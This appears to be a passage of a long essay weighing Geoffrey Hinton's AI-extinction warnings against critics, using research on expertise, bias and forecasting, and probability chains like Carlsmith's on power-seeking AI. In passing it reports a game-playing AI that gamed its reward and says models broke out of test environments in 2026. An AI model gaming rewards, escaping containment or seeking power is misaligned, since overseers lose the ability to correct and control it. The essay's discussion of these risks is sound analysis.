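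Cowen makes a better argument in a passage reproduced in his Marginal Revolution post *Who are the real AI experts?* National security specialists study how destructive acts spread through a society, and he had not seen many of them resign to become "AI Cassandras". They have some of the social knowledge that computer scientists lack, so their calm should count for something. But Cowen was writing in the spring of 2023, when many of them had probably not yet studied the subject. A retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has since signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, though one signature is weak evidence of wider alarm among these specialists.

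### If nobody is an expert

Cowen admits in the column that the debate is "still largely about priors", the beliefs people start from. His own are that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that the world has survived technological upheavals before, that nations will always be rivals, and that intellectuals too easily talk themselves into expecting doom. He thinks the people who fear AI see society as more fragile, find it easier to imagine AI systems coordinating with one another, and have more faith in regulation. He says the question of who is an expert on which set of priors is more realistic "isn't quite answerable". Economists who disagree about the minimum wage can at least compare models and studies, but he sees nothing so rigorous in the debate about AI.

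After this admission, Cowen can no longer claim that the true experts are elsewhere, but he still has a stronger argument. If Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% comes mostly from a general sense that civilisation is fragile, and only slightly from what he learned by training neural networks, then he would be almost as likely to issue his warning if AI were safe as if it were dangerous, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. This argument does not require a better expert than Hinton, only that his conclusion depends on a belief that did not come from his expertise.

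Some people who take the danger seriously accept part of this. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, another forum post, credits Hinton, Bengio and LeCun with sticking with neural networks through years when the approach yielded little. But the pioneers, like nearly everyone else, failed to foresee how fast AI would advance, and the writer concludes that "there are no real experts in this domain", at least none comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb could do. The post still recommends giving the three more weight than most other sources, but changing one's mind less than a friend of the writer's had after hearing Hinton.

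Hinton's priors cannot fully explain his estimate of the risk, because the new systems made him much more worried in 2023. He had presumably held his beliefs about the fragility of civilisation for decades. Those beliefs may account for much of the level of his estimate, but the rise seems to have come from the systems themselves, which he was well placed to judge.

### What the specialists leave out

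Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech has studied information technology policy for four decades and had never seen people predict doom from a technology before AI. Georgia Tech quotes him as saying that computer scientists often misjudge social and political consequences because they are "so focused on the AI's mechanisms", and so overwhelmed by its success, that they are not very good at putting it into social and historical context.

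The *Journal of Cyber Policy* published Mueller's paper, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), after the Internet Governance Project (2024), which he directs, publicised an early version of his argument. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Mueller thinks the idea is confused, because nobody agrees on what human intelligence is. He also thinks that people who fear AGI attribute human traits to machines.

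One of Mueller's examples is a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game by circling the course, which scored more points than winning the race. People who worry about AI see such cases as small examples of a machine pursuing something its makers did not intend. Mueller sees a badly designed reward, and compares the problem to one he knows from regulated industries, where clever people find ways to do harm while obeying the rules. He says that programmers can fix the machine, and that a rogue AI would need robots, power and infrastructure to survive without people. He would rather have separate rules for each use of AI, with copyright law covering the data that companies collect and drug regulators covering medicine.

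A policy scholar can contribute the comparison with regulated industries, which a computer scientist might miss. However, Mueller's reassurance depends on people being able to correct a machine that misbehaves, which is a claim about machines. The boat program could not tell that anyone was about to change it and could not prevent the change. Hinton worries that this may not hold for systems much more capable than their makers. On that point, Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is better evidence than anything in the history of regulation. Mueller's view that AI does not act autonomously has also become harder to defend since the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments.

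Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) tested the broader complaint against what specialists have published. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic research, for work on AI and existential risk, and found 233 items. After they removed duplicates and papers that did not meet their criteria, 81 remained, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. Among other things, they asked what the papers said about the conditions any future AI depends on, such as investment, chips, institutions and politics.

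Almost none of the papers adequately addressed these conditions. Most treated AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities keep growing. Computer scientists and engineers wrote most of this literature, and analytic philosophers wrote some of it. Few papers drew on the social sciences. One of the exceptions was a paper by David Thorstad, who argued that shortages of resources and the laws of physics would slow AI's growth.

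This is better evidence for Cowen's side than the Einstein story, because it comes from reading what the specialists wrote. But much of the argument about AI risk takes place in books, blogs and reports that the search excluded, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics of the idea seem to publish outside these databases. They are also far from neutral, since they describe the feared futures as "wishful worries" and some of the papers' confidence as almost messianic. Their search predates the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which does discuss shortages of computing power and the danger of a state escaping the checks on its power.

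Papers that leave society out may overstate or understate the risk. Including regulators who step in early might have lowered their estimates, while including governments racing one another to build the most powerful system might have raised them.

### Hayek's objection to his own prize

Friedrich Hayek shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 1974. In his banquet speech, he said he would have advised against creating the prize. One of his reasons was that it gives an individual "an authority which in economics no man ought to possess".

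People often quote that line without the exemption that follows it. Hayek said that the problem "does not matter in the natural sciences", where a scientist mainly influences fellow experts, who "will soon cut him down to size if he exceeds his competence". An economist mainly influences politicians, journalists, civil servants and the general public, who cannot correct him in this way. The press treats a laureate in economics as competent on every problem of society, until he may come to believe it himself. He may even feel a public duty to speak on problems he has never specially studied. Hayek was "almost inclined" to suggest that laureates swear an oath never to exceed the limits of their competence in public.

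Hayek exempted natural scientists because of the audience they usually have. Hinton, whose prize is in physics, is exempt on a literal reading, but when he talks about extinction, he addresses the journalists and politicians Hayek worried about.

Hinton's peers can still correct him on technical questions, and some, like LeCun, readily disagree with him. They are much less able to correct him on how companies or governments will behave, because most of them know no more about that than he does. Hayek's worry therefore applies to what Hinton says about society, but hardly at all to what he says about neural networks.

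In his speech, Hayek reasoned about how prestige works but named no laureate who had misled the public. He was warning about economists, so the speech is also a poor reason to turn from Hinton to them. The warning applies to Cowen's column too, since Cowen is an economist and was trying to influence laymen.

### Trespassing on a hybrid question

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons, and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested this and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his promotion of the vitamin and grew rich. Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as a leading example of "epistemic trespassing", which means judging a question without the evidence or skills its field requires.

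Pauling crossed an obvious boundary. Boundaries are harder to see with what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which can be answered reliably only by combining evidence or skills from two or more fields. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, a question that involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who answers it confidently from geology alone is trespassing, perhaps without noticing.

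Whether AI will cause human extinction is clearly a question of this kind. The answer depends on how capable and controllable future systems will be, and on how companies, armies and governments will act under pressure. Hardly anyone is an expert on all of that. By Ballantyne's standard, nearly everybody who confidently answers yes or no is trespassing.

Ballantyne holds that experts who realise they are trespassing should become less confident, unless they have a good defence. He considers three:

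- The other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the question.
- The expert's own field has already settled the matter.
- The expert's skills carry over to the other field.

Someone who thinks no government or army could resist a superintelligence might try the first of these, because political science would then have little to add. But Ballantyne points out that it is much easier to dismiss a field than to know it has nothing to offer. Hinton cannot use the second, because he does not think the matter is settled. On the third, Ballantyne and Dunning write in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that skills are less likely to transfer the further people stray from their own field. Ballantyne compares the trespasser to a classical pianist who claims to play bebop without having studied jazz. A listener could test the pianist's claim by asking for a tune, but there is no similar way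 to test whether Hinton is good at predicting extinctions.

Ballantyne concludes that when experts discover they have trespassed, they learn something about how they formed a belief but gain no direct evidence that it is false. Showing that Hinton is trespassing therefore does not show that the risk is low. Hinton should be less sure of his range, but the true figure could lie above it as easily as below it.

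An expert can also work respectably on a hybrid question by learning the other field, answering only the part that belongs to his own, or making his claim conditional. He might say, for example, that if governments do not restrain the companies, people will probably lose control of the machines. Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require some trespassing and suggests that people should "never trespass alone", but test their answers on colleagues from the other fields. Chan and colleagues followed this advice by including an economist and a philosopher among their co-authors. The signatories of the 2023 statement could all sign the same sentence without examining one another's reasons.

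### Who owns the question?

Philosophers disagree about how strict to be with trespassers. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a justified trespasser must also know how to defer, and to whom. To defer, in their sense, is to take the opinions and the shape of the debates in a field very seriously, and to be cautious about dissent. People learn how to do this through long experience in a field, so trespassers almost always lack the know-how.

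Hinton does defer to some extent, since his published estimate allows for other people's opinions. Levy and Varley would presumably want to know whose opinions these are. After a lifetime of work on neural networks, Hinton knows which computer scientists to take seriously, but he is unlikely to have learned from that work which historians or scholars of international relations to consult, or which of their disputes matter here.

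The economics writer Noah Smith objects to the idea of epistemic trespassing because somebody has to decide who owns a question. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* he argues that communities of experts mostly certify one another. This often works well, but it also allows a group to occupy a subject without knowing much about it, which he calls epistemic squatting. His main example is a school of macroeconomists whose models, he says, bore little resemblance to reality. They cited one another's papers, won Nobel Prizes, and, in his view, gave very bad advice during and after the 2008 financial crisis.

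Smith also thinks Ballantyne overlooks the good that outsiders do. They bring new ideas, force insiders to improve, and feel less pressure to agree with the insiders. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued publicly that masks were useful, against the guidance of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control. The official experts later admitted they had been wrong. Cowen remembers the pandemic as a time when experts cared too much about safety, but in this case the outsider wanted more precaution than the experts did.

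The question of AI and extinction doesn't belong to any established field, so it is hard to say whose field Hinton is trespassing on. Ballantyne accuses the biologist Richard Dawkins of trespassing on the philosophy of religion, but Smith says that a man who has made religion his main subject for a decade may by now be a scholar of it. People who have spent years on AI risk could claim the same. But Smith also says that chemists can prove their expertise by producing useful results with chemicals, whereas in fields such as religion and philosophy it is hard to find an objective test of who is right. There is no such test for predictions of an AI catastrophe either. Smith's argument therefore implies that Hinton has as much right to speak as anyone, but it gives no reason to think he is reliable.

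### Economists as trespassers

Cowen also goes outside his own field when he writes in the column that even very impressive AIs "probably will not possess all the requisite skills" to destroy or enslave people. His reason is partly social, that intelligence is far from the dominant factor in human affairs, and an economist may well be able to defend it. But his claim also depends on what skills future machines will have, and Cowen knows much less about that than Hinton does. If speaking outside his field is a reason for Hinton to be less confident that AI is dangerous, it is equally a reason for Cowen to be less confident that it is not.

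Since then, economists have issued their own warning, the "We Must Act Now" statement of July 2026, and Axios lists Cowen among its signatories. Henderson, an economist who agreed that AI could transform the economy, was disappointed that Cowen had signed, because he thought the call to "steer" AI sounded like government control. Signing did not commit Cowen to any view about extinction. But in 2023 he had criticized Hinton for suggesting that AI might take away more than drudgery and for offering no cost-benefit analysis. The statement he signed three years later names large-scale job displacement as a possible risk and is too short to include such an analysis.

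John Cochrane, who attacked the statement, sounded much more like the Cowen of 2023. He wrote that he was glad no self-appointed policymaker had decided to steer the development of the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu defended the statement, arguing that the industry's pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work. All three are economists, so a reader who follows Cowen's original advice to look for expertise outside computer science will find the same kind of disagreement there.

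Smith refused to sign, and in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* he argues that nobody can tell in advance whether an invention will replace workers or make them more useful, just as James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power. He thinks AI researchers have predicted the effects on employment badly and that Acemoglu has done no better. Yet Smith also writes that AI presents "a very severe security threat", though he has no more professional standing on security than Hinton has on jobs.

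## Whether exceptional ability in one field carries over to judgement about society

Deferring to Hinton about the future of society makes sense only if whatever made him a great computer scientist also makes him a better judge of other things. Cowen and Mueller deny that it does, but they assume that people who study society for a living would judge better. Psychologists have tested versions of both ideas for decades and found little support for either.

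### What brilliance is made of

People use the word "brilliant" for several abilities that psychologists measure separately. Intelligence is general reasoning ability, which IQ tests measure with puzzles that need little special knowledge. Expertise comes from experience and training, so a very intelligent person who has never fought a fire is no expert on fires. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that people can learn from experience only if it gives them quick and accurate feedback, which requires a fairly predictable task. Someone who has picked stocks for forty years may therefore not be an expert.

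The psychologist Keith Stanovich defines rationality as forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. Intelligence tests miss part of this. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) reviewed research on myside bias, the tendency to treat evidence and arguments in ways that favour one's existing beliefs. In one type of experiment, people list arguments for and against a position, and they usually think of more for their own side. The size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence.

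Wisdom is harder to define. Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, treats it largely as a way of reasoning about difficult situations. He describes wise people as recognising the limits of their knowledge, considering how things look to others, expecting circumstances to change and looking for compromise. Inventing the Boltzmann machine does not require skill at this kind of reasoning.

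A Nobel Prize in physics is strong evidence of intelligence and of expertise in one subject, but weak evidence of rationality or wisdom. Hinton's conduct since 2023 is better evidence about those. He changed his mind about his own life's work, and he lowered his published estimate of the danger because other people disagreed with him. Someone with severe myside bias would have found both difficult.

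### Clever people and their biases

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that about half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard get this wrong, as do up to 90% at somewhat less selective universities. Ability clearly helps, but about half of a very able group still didn't do a check that takes seconds.

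Able people are also not especially good at noticing their own biases. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich gave people short descriptions of several biases and asked how prone they and the average person were to each. Participants thought themselves less biased than other people on every item, a pattern known as the bias blind spot. The blind spot was larger among those who reported higher scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, and those who did better on trick questions like the one about the bat and ball. Performance on actual tests of bias was mostly unrelated to ability or the size of the blind spot, so the abler participants had little basis for thinking themselves less biased.

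Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, ran two further experiments, with 653 and 404 adults from Canada and the United States. They gave participants a short reasoning test instead of relying on self-reported scores. In both experiments the correlation between ability and the blind spot was 0.20, so differences in ability account for only about 4% of the differences in the blind spot.

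The second experiment also measured six biases directly. Participants with higher ability were less prone to three of them:

- anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it
- outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by how it happened to turn out
- belief bias, in which people accept a bad argument because they like its conclusion

They were no less prone to self-serving bias, to the halo effect (letting one good quality influence how they judged other qualities) or to a common error about the probability of combined events. Mandel and colleagues also doubt that the blind spot is wholly a failure of self-knowledge. Participants have just read that people in general show a bias, which gives them a reason to rate the average person as biased but no such reason to rate themselves that way.

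Jonah Lehrer popularised a distorted version of the 2012 result in a *New Yorker* article headlined "Why smart people are stupid". *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a forum post, points out that West, Meserve and Stanovich themselves say that most biases are weaker in people of higher ability, and that the blind spot is unusual in being stronger in them. So the research doesn't justify dismissing Hinton on the ground that geniuses are unusually biased, but it does undermine the argument that a brilliant person who feels sure of having considered a question fairly has probably done so. That applies equally to LeCun, who is just as eminent and feels just as sure of the opposite view.

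Another well-known experiment seemed to show that ability can make things worse. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study. For some, the study was about a new skin cream, and the table showed how many patients got better or worse with and without it. Suppose 200 patients improved with the cream and 80 got worse, while 100 improved without it and 20 got worse. Many people see that 200 is more than 80, or more than 100, and conclude that the cream works. But 71% of those who used it improved, against 83% of those who did not, so patients did better without it. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

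People who were good with numbers did much better on the skin cream problem. Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime going up or down. Their answers depended partly on their politics, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues think these people used their skill selectively, to reach the answer their own side would prefer. On their account, being wrong about a public question usually does a person no harm, whereas disagreeing with friends and colleagues about it may do a lot.

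Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this effect, which would be a serious reason to distrust clever people on any divisive subject if it held generally. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues ran a modified version about immigration with 746 people in Western Europe. Participants again tended to misread data they didn't like, but the most numerate were no more polarised than the rest. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists several other teams that failed to find the effect and describes the science as "hardly settled". In a Swedish version about immigration and crime, skill with numbers gave people some protection against the bias. Kahan and colleagues also think the effect is rare, because few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Whether AI risk has become one probably depends on where a person works and who their friends are.

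### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is unreliable and Klein had spent much of his studying people with superb intuitions. They found that they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert's hunch.

Klein's favourite examples are fire commanders and nurses. Commanders at a burning building usually think of one plan, imagine carrying it out, and adopt it if they see no problem, rather than comparing options. Nurses in intensive care for newborns could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers questioned the nurses about particular cases, they found that the nurses were responding to real signs,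 some not yet in the medical literature.

Kahneman, by contrast, interviewed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, and came away with a strong sense of knowing how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but the feeling of insight persisted. He and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, because it depends largely on how well the evidence fits together rather than on how good the evidence is.

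They explain the difference by treating intuition as recognition. An expert notices a cue, and the cue brings back something learned from earlier cases. This can work only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. A regular environment can still include a lot of chance, as poker does. But a stock trader is unlikely to find public information that predicts a share's price, because the price would already reflect it.

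Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician was proud of his ability to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that sorted professions by whether experience produced real skill. Physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges did well. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be excellent at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness within a profession "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. A physicist's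 place on the good list therefore reflects skill at physics problems and doesn't show skill at other work.

The same two conditions can be applied to the judgements that AI researchers make:

| Judgement | Regular patterns to learn? | When feedback comes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a change to a neural network will help it learn | Many | Hours to weeks |
| How capable a much larger model will be | Some | Months |
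| How AI will change employment or politics | Few, and they shift | Years to decades |
| Whether AI will cause human extinction | No earlier case | Too late to help |

People who train neural networks can test a guess by experiment and soon find out whether it was right. After thousands of rounds, their hunches about neural networks deserve respect. Hinton has had decades of this practice, but he has had none at predicting what governments do in a crisis or how a labour market adjusts to a new machine, and nobody has had any at predicting human extinction.

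This weakens the authority of a number based on a hunch, such as Hinton's personal figure of more than 50%. It matters less when experts give reasons, because other people can check those reasons. Chan and colleagues' estimate of the returns to research effort, for example, does not depend on intuition trained on earlier intelligence explosions.

Klein also counts the ability to recognise that a situation is abnormal, and unlike anything one has met before, as a mark of real expertise, which favours the people giving the warnings. A fire commander who says that a fire is behaving strangely is worth listening to even if he can't say what will happen next. Much of what Hinton and Bengio reported in 2023 was of this kind, because the new systems did things their experience had not led them to expect. Their experience helps much less with the further claim that this unexpected behaviour will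 end in extinction.

### How well social scientists predict society

If building AI teaches people little about society, asking those who study society may not help much. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, collected experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events and compared them with what happened over some fifteen years. Kahneman and Klein report that these highly educated and experienced people forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

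Kahneman and Klein think Tetlock's experts failed because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They argue that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. They conclude that long-term forecasting of this kind is "simply impossible". Tetlock's results cannot support a claim that strong, since they show only that the experts he tested failed. The claim would also count against everybody in the AI debate, including Cowen, whose belief that decentralised societies will cope with AI is a long-term forecast about society.

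A more recent test covered topics that social scientists know especially well. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments held during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists predicted up to 12 measures of American society for each month of the next year, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, political polarisation and racial bias. They had more than three years of past data to work from. Six months later, 120 teams, some new and some returning, predicted the remaining six months using newer data.

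The organisers compared the scientists' first set of forecasts with those of 802 members of the public who saw the same data. Overall, the scientists were no more accurate. They did better on four of the 12 measures, but the evidence for an advantage was strong only for life satisfaction.

The organisers also compared the scientists with three methods that require no knowledge of society: taking the average of past values, assuming random drift, and extending a straight line. In the first tournament the scientists beat all three on only one measure, people's stated stereotypes about women and careers. In the second they beat all three on five measures. On political polarisation, a central topic in social science, their errors in the second tournament were about twice as large as those of the straight line.

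These results resemble those of the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing expert predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate almost every time, although they used only part of the information the experts had. One reason is that people are inconsistent. In a later study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a researcher built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighed the scores. Nearly every formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it always gave the same answer to the same case.

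Expertise did help a little in the tournaments. Teams did better if one of their members had published research on the topic they were predicting, though this explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Previous experience of forecasting tournaments helped about as much. Simple models were more accurate than complicated ones. About half the teams relied on theory or intuition instead of data, and in the first tournament those teams did no better than the public. The teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, as Kahneman and Klein would have predicted.

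The pandemic made forecasting unusually hard. Several measures jumped in the spring and summer of 2020 and then drifted back toward normal, and many teams had assumed that they would stay close to recent levels. But someone might want a social scientist's advice about AI precisely when events are disruptive, and the teams' typical mistake was to predict too little change. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average error for the same six months fell by about a fifth when they forecast with newer data, which included some of the disruption.

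Hinton has no record of predicting how society will change, but social scientists have a poor one, which weakens the case for trusting them over computer scientists on AI. Their record also comes from easier questions, since predicting next spring's life satisfaction from monthly figures should be far simpler than predicting how the world will respond to machines that nobody has built yet.

Social scientists have useful knowledge even when they predict badly. PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023) covers a related project in which psychologists also predicted badly. One of the researchers told PsyPost that the public still expects scientists to take part in decisions, and that the scientists were more aware of how uncertain such predictions are. Explaining a process and predicting its course are different skills.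 An economist who can't predict how many jobs AI will eliminate by 2035 may still know that a proposed remedy has failed five times before.

Researchers also predict well when the question resembles those they meet in their work. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, researchers' forecasts of a behavioural study's results had an average correlation of 0.61 with the real effects, compared with 0.38 for forecasts that participants recruited at a university made before getting any help from AI. Behavioural scientists see the results of many experiments, which gives them the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, but they have only one history of the world from which to learn how societies change.

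### What intelligence does for a forecaster

Forecasting still involves skill. From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock helped run the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events for a research agency of the US intelligence services. Volunteers who scored higher on tests of reasoning tended to forecast more accurately, as did those who knew more about politics or were more open-minded in their thinking. This is direct evidence that general ability carries over to questions about society, and it counts against the view that a brilliant scientist's opinion on politics is worth no more than a stranger's.

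But most of the project's questions had answers within a year or so, and volunteers received scores that showed them how they were doing. People estimating the chance of extinction by 2055 get no such feedback. A more basic difficulty is that nearly everyone with a prominent view on AI risk is highly intelligent. Ability may be a reason to listen to Hinton rather than to a randomly chosen passer-by, but not rather than to LeCun, Acemoglu or Cowen.

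### The Nobel disease

People who distrust eminent scientists outside their own fields speak of the "Nobel disease", the supposed tendency of laureates to embrace foolish ideas after winning the prize. Kary Mullis, who won the chemistry prize for a way of copying DNA, later denied that HIV causes AIDS. The most famous case is Linus Pauling, who promoted huge doses of vitamin C.

Ballantyne treats Pauling's mistake about medicine as a warning that good thinking in one field doesn't carry over to another. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, a forum post, objects that Pauling may have reasoned as well as ever but lacked the evidence that medical researchers had. If so, the remedy for a trespasser is to learn more about the new field. The post also suggests that a record of learning new fields quickly should count in a person's favour.

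But missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, because Pauling accused the medical researchers of fraud even after their tests had given him the evidence he needed. Outsiders can watch for this reaction. An eminent expert from another field who takes the specialists' criticism seriously deserves more trust than one who decides that they must be dishonest.

Pauling had also spoken outside his field before. In the 1950s he campaigned against testing nuclear weapons in the open air, partly because he believed the radioactive fallout would cause cancer and birth defects. These were questions for geneticists and doctors, not chemists, but many geneticists shared his concern. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop such tests. Ignoring him then because he was only a chemist would have meant missing a sound warning, though it would have been a worse mistake to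 take vitamin C for cancer later because he had been right about fallout. The reactions of specialists in the relevant fields distinguished the two cases at the time, but there is no established field of AI catastrophe whose specialists could assess Hinton's warnings in the same way.

Critics who cite the Nobel disease usually list laureates who went wrong. Such a list doesn't show that laureates are especially prone to error unless we also know how common the same kind of error is among similar people who never won. More than 600 people have won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine. Suppose 20 of them, about 3%, came to hold some absurd belief. If the rate is also 3% among equally old and successful scientists without a prize, laureates are no more prone to such beliefs than their peers, and if it is 6%, they are less prone. Nobody seems to have counted, and the comparison would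 be hard to make because a retired chemist's strange ideas about vitamins rarely make the news unless he has won a Nobel Prize.

Even a careful count of this kind would give only the share of laureates who ever say something foolish, and anyone who says enough in public eventually will. Someone deciding how seriously to take Hinton needs to know how often laureates are wrong when they issue a grave warning outside their own field. Pauling's warning about fallout would count in the laureates' favour, and his claims about vitamin C would be excluded because they were not warnings.

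## Which parts of the risk question are technical and which are social

A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe combines several judgements, and someone can be very good at one and poor at another. Cowen and Mueller stress the judgements about society, while people who defer to Hinton tend to be thinking of those about machines. Splitting the forecast into steps makes it easier to see how much depends on each one and who can judge it.

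### Four links in a chain

For AI to ruin civilisation because people lose control of it, four things must all happen. AI must become capable enough to be dangerous, and its developers must fail to make its aims safe. Companies and governments must fail to notice and correct the problem in time. The result must also be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

| Link | Illustrative probability | Who knows most about it |
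|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough to be dangerous | 0.6 | People who build AI, and economists who study investment in chips and energy |
| Its aims are unsafe | 0.4 | Researchers who study alignment |
| Companies and governments fail to correct it | 0.3 | Political scientists, historians of technology, regulators and safety engineers |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.5 | Specialists in pandemics, weapons and disaster recovery, and moral philosophers |

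Each probability after the first assumes that every event above it in the table has happened. The 0.3, for example, is the chance that society fails to correct an AI that is both capable and unsafe. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

Suppose two people disagree only about how society will respond. One trusts institutions and puts society's chance of failure at 0.05, for a total risk of 0.6%. The other puts it at 0.6 and gets 7.2%, twelve times as much. Disagreement about the AI's aims has a similar effect. With society's chance of failure back at 0.3, raising the chance of unsafe aims from 0.1 to 0.8 raises the total from 0.9% to 7.2%. Two people who disagree about both could end up at 0.15% and 14.4%, almost a hundredfold difference, while agreeing about how capable AI will become and how bad the result would be.

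Hinton's 10% to 20% doesn't show what he thinks about each link. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made his guesses visible. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a probability for each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true:

- Developers will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI that makes plans, understands how to gain power and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy (65%).
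- They will have strong incentives to build it (80%).
- It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of these systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
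- That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of six claims, which gave about 5%. The first three claims are mostly about technology and multiply to about 21%. The last three are mostly about how people respond and how bad the outcome is, and they multiply to about 25%. The social claims therefore lower the total almost as much as the technical ones. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

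The last claim, that a future in which machines have taken charge would be terrible, is largely a moral question. Engineers have no special authority on it, and Carlsmith says he hadn't thought about it very much. He also warns against taking his total too seriously. When he tried low and high values for each claim, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood.

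### Where such chains go wrong

People who multiply probabilities in this way often forget that the links affect one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress will be very fast. If it is fast, the chance of unsafe aims is 60% and the chance that society fails to correct them is 50%. If it is slow, the chances are 20% and 10%. The averages are 40% and 30%, the same as in the table. But both failures are more likely when progress is fast, so the chance of both is 16%, not the 12% that comes from multiplying the averages. The total rises from 3.6% to 4.8%.

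But an unsafe AI can also make society less likely to fail, if it frightens people early enough. Carlsmith expects that serious failures would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, possibly too much.

A related mistake is called the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Trump's early victories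 were evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so the later stages should have looked easier.

Silver could at least watch the early stages happen, whereas someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has to imagine them. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a forum post on the same mistake, warns that people struggle to change their minds enough in response to something they have only imagined. Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning in stages, because anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Carlsmith replies that a one-step forecast can hide how many things would have to happen. He also tried a version with three claims and got about 5% again, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of six.

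Finally, there may be several routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his claims were false. For example, someone might build one out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He also leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. If one of these had an independent 3% chance, the total would rise from 3.6% to about 6.5%. The AI might do exactly what its user wanted, so the danger would come mainly from people and would remain even if AI reliably followed its user's intentions.

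The total from a chain is therefore unreliable and often too low. A chain is more useful for finding where two people disagree.

### How much time society would have

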